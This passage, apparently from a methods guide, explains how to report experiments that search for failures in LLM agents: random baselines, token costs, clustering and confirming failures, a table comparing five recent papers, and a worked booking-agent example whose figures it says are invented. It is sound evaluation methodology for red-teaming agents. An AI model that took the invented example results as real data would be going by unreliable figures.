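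The rule for sorting failures into kinds needs the same care. Klees and colleagues tested a common rule that groups crashes by the last few functions the program called. It divided nine bugs into 595 groups, and about 16% of the groups contained crashes from more than one bug. The rule therefore exaggerated the number of bugs and also hid some of them. Huang, Ma and colleagues sorted the agent failures from ProbeAgent into 536 kinds, but this number depends on an adjustable similarity margin. Researchers can vary such settings to see whether their conclusion changes. In *DreamTest*, the new method kept its advantage in variety for nearly every number of clusters from 2 to 40.

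The next table lists the figures that a paper should give and the basis for each recommendation.

| Figure | What to include | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Random failure rate | Failed trials, total trials, confidence interval and distribution | Inferred from falsification benchmarks, where easy and hard requirements gave very different comparisons |
| Discovery curve | Results at every budget up to the full one, with the variation between runs | Klees and colleagues |
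| Cost | Trials and tokens, including proposals, judge calls, rejected tests and confirmation | Oved and colleagues for tokens; the full list is inferred |
| Distinct failures | The count, the rule and how the count changes with the rule's settings | Klees and colleagues for counting bugs; the check on settings is inferred |
| Confirmation | The share of reported failures that recur in new trials | *DreamTest* for rerunning; repeated new trials are inferred from chance failures in agents |
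| Independent runs | The number of runs, every p-value and the effect sizes | Arcuri and Briand; Schloegel and colleagues |
| Tuning | The settings tried, the systems used and the trials spent | Inferred from the cost of tuning optimizers |

A search method tuned on the same agent used in the final comparison may also work only on that agent. Schloegel and colleagues cite earlier advice to develop a fuzzer on one set of test programs and evaluate it on a separate set. A researcher could likewise tune a search on a retail agent and test it on the booking agent.

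### What five recent papers reported

*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) shows why a paper should count tokens. It compares ordinary conversations between an agent and a simulated customer with conversations that branch into alternative continuations. On airline tasks, one conversation per task with up to two branches exposed failures in 40 tasks and used 473,000 tokens. Five ordinary conversations per task also exposed failures in 40 tasks, but used 903,000 tokens. One ordinary conversation per task exposed failures in 32 tasks, but comparing branching with that baseline alone would have ignored the extra tokens that branching used.

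The table compares this paper with four others from 2025 and 2026. Mehta and colleagues tested agents that were not language models.

| Paper | Comparison methods | Budget or cost | What counted as a find | Repetition and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maji and Ghose Chowdhury | Uniform, random, two greedy rules, perfect-information bound | Seven budgets in trials, plus dollars | Every failed trial, weighted by impact | 30 reorderings of the same recorded trials |
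| Sorokin and colleagues | Random, combinatorial, search without a variety score | Two hours per run | Every failing request, with clusters counted separately | Six runs per set-up |
| Huang, Ma and colleagues | None for the choice of tests | Building, checking and running tests | Each diagnosed error, then groups of similar errors | Three trials per test, plus related tests |
| Mehta and colleagues | Two guided fuzzers, GPT-4o draws | 10,000 configurations; 12 hours for each fuzzer run | Distinct failures | A planner checked whether tasks had a solution |
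| *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* | Ordinary conversations | Curves by total tokens | Distinct tasks with a failure | One and five conversations per task |

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury come closest to reporting all the listed baselines. They also fixed the main setting of their Thompson sampling method before the experiment and reported results for other values separately, so readers can tell they did not choose the setting for its results. Their main omissions are an impact-weighted random baseline and a count of distinct failing scenarios.

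Sorokin and colleagues report strong unguided baselines. Adding a version of their method with shuffled scores would show how much of its lead comes from the scores rather than from crossover and mutation.

The obvious baseline for Huang, Ma and colleagues to add is a version of their method that chooses the next test category at random. They started with benchmark tasks that the agent had already failed once, which is sensible for diagnosis, but a comparison would have to give random sampling the same starting tasks. Their related tests are the most thorough check in the table on whether a failure recurs.

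### A filled-in example for the booking agent

Suppose a researcher proposes an evolutionary search for the booking agent's failures. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The tester controls the request, the database state and the tool faults. Every method uses the same language model to write valid requests. The database check determines whether a trial failed, while the evolutionary search gets its fitness signal from a judge.

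Each run has 20 million tokens for searching. A random trial uses 1,000 tokens for the proposal and 39,000 for the agent and simulated customer, so random sampling gets 500 trials. An evolutionary search trial uses another 5,000 for a longer prompt and 5,000 for the judge, so evolutionary search gets 400 trials.

The researcher ran 100 trials of a retail agent under each of ten groups of settings, using 50 million tokens. Two failures count as the same kind if the agent broke the same policy rule with the same tool call. Two people independently sorted 50 failures by this definition and agreed on 46.

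At the end of each run, the researcher retests up to ten candidate kinds of failure in ten new trials each. A kind counts only if at least four of those trials fail. The retests use up to 3.9 million more tokens per run, and every method has the same allowance.

Across ten runs, 200 of the 5,000 random trials failed, a failure rate of 4.0% (95% confidence interval 3.5% to 4.6%) when every combination of settings is equally likely. The table gives medians over the ten runs. The effect sizes and p-values compare the evolutionary search with each baseline on the number of confirmed kinds of failure after 20 million tokens.

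| Method | Trials | Failed trials | Kinds at 5 million tokens | Kinds at 20 million tokens | Effect size | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 400 | 60 | 4 | 8 | | |
| With shuffled scores | 400 | 20 | 3 | 6 | 0.85 | 0.009 |
| Greedy rule | 500 | 65 | 4 | 7.5 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Independent model draws | 500 | 45 | 4 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Combinatorial sample | 500 | 24 | 3 | 6 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
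| Random sampling | 500 | 20 | 3 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.005 |

A paper with only the first and last rows could correctly report three times as many failed trials as random sampling and an effect size of 0.88, but the other rows support a narrower claim. Shuffling the scores makes the search worse, so the scores help. There is little evidence that evolution uses them better than the greedy rule does. Independent draws also come close to evolution without any feedback, and ten runs are too few to tell whether the remaining difference is real.

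The researcher can also test the methods on the smaller version with 50 combinations of request and tool condition. If the agent fails at least 40% of the time on six of them and the evolutionary search finds five, readers learn how much the search missed, at least on this simplified problem.

### When agent trials are too expensive

The full example would use about 1.5 billion tokens, including tuning and the 1,000 trials for the smaller version. That is about $1,500 at an average price of $1 per million tokens, or $15,000 at $10 per million. A researcher could reasonably object that few groups can afford this for every method and agent. Arcuri and Briand allow for expensive tests, but they ask researchers who use fewer runs to explain why and to report the experiments' total time.

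Several items on the list take almost no extra work. Researchers who log every trial can use the logs to draw the discovery curve and add up the tokens, and they can describe the tuning in a paragraph. If the methods choose from a fixed set, researchers can also compare them on recorded trials, as Maji and Ghose Chowdhury did.

The random baseline can be cheaper too, because it does not need separate runs. From one pool of N random trials, the tester can calculate the average number of kinds that a smaller random sample of n trials would find:

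S(n) = Σ [1 − C(N − Nᵢ, n) / C(N, n)],

where Nᵢ is the number of trials in the pool that showed kind i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b trials from a. If a kind appears in two of 1,000 trials, for example, a sample of 500 has a 75% chance of including it. One pool of 1,000 trials therefore gives the whole random curve up to 500 trials, instead of the 5,000 trials in the example. It also provides the random failure rate. The estimate is less certain than one from ten separate runs, and it leaves out any kind that did not appear in the pool.

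If money is short, a paper should prioritize the random baseline, which shows whether the failures were simply common, and confirmation on new trials, which shows whether they were due to chance. The shuffled version comes next, ahead of the greedy rule and the evenly spread sample.

For the booking agent, a pool of 1,000 random trials, five runs of the evolutionary search, five runs with shuffled scores, and confirmation for all of them would take about 280 million tokens, less than a fifth of what the full design would use. Five runs of each version can still give a p-value below 0.01 if every normal run beats every shuffled one, but they will miss smaller differences. If even this takes too many tokens, the researcher can drop the shuffled runs. The paper could still show that the method finds more failures than random sampling, but not that feedback caused the gain.
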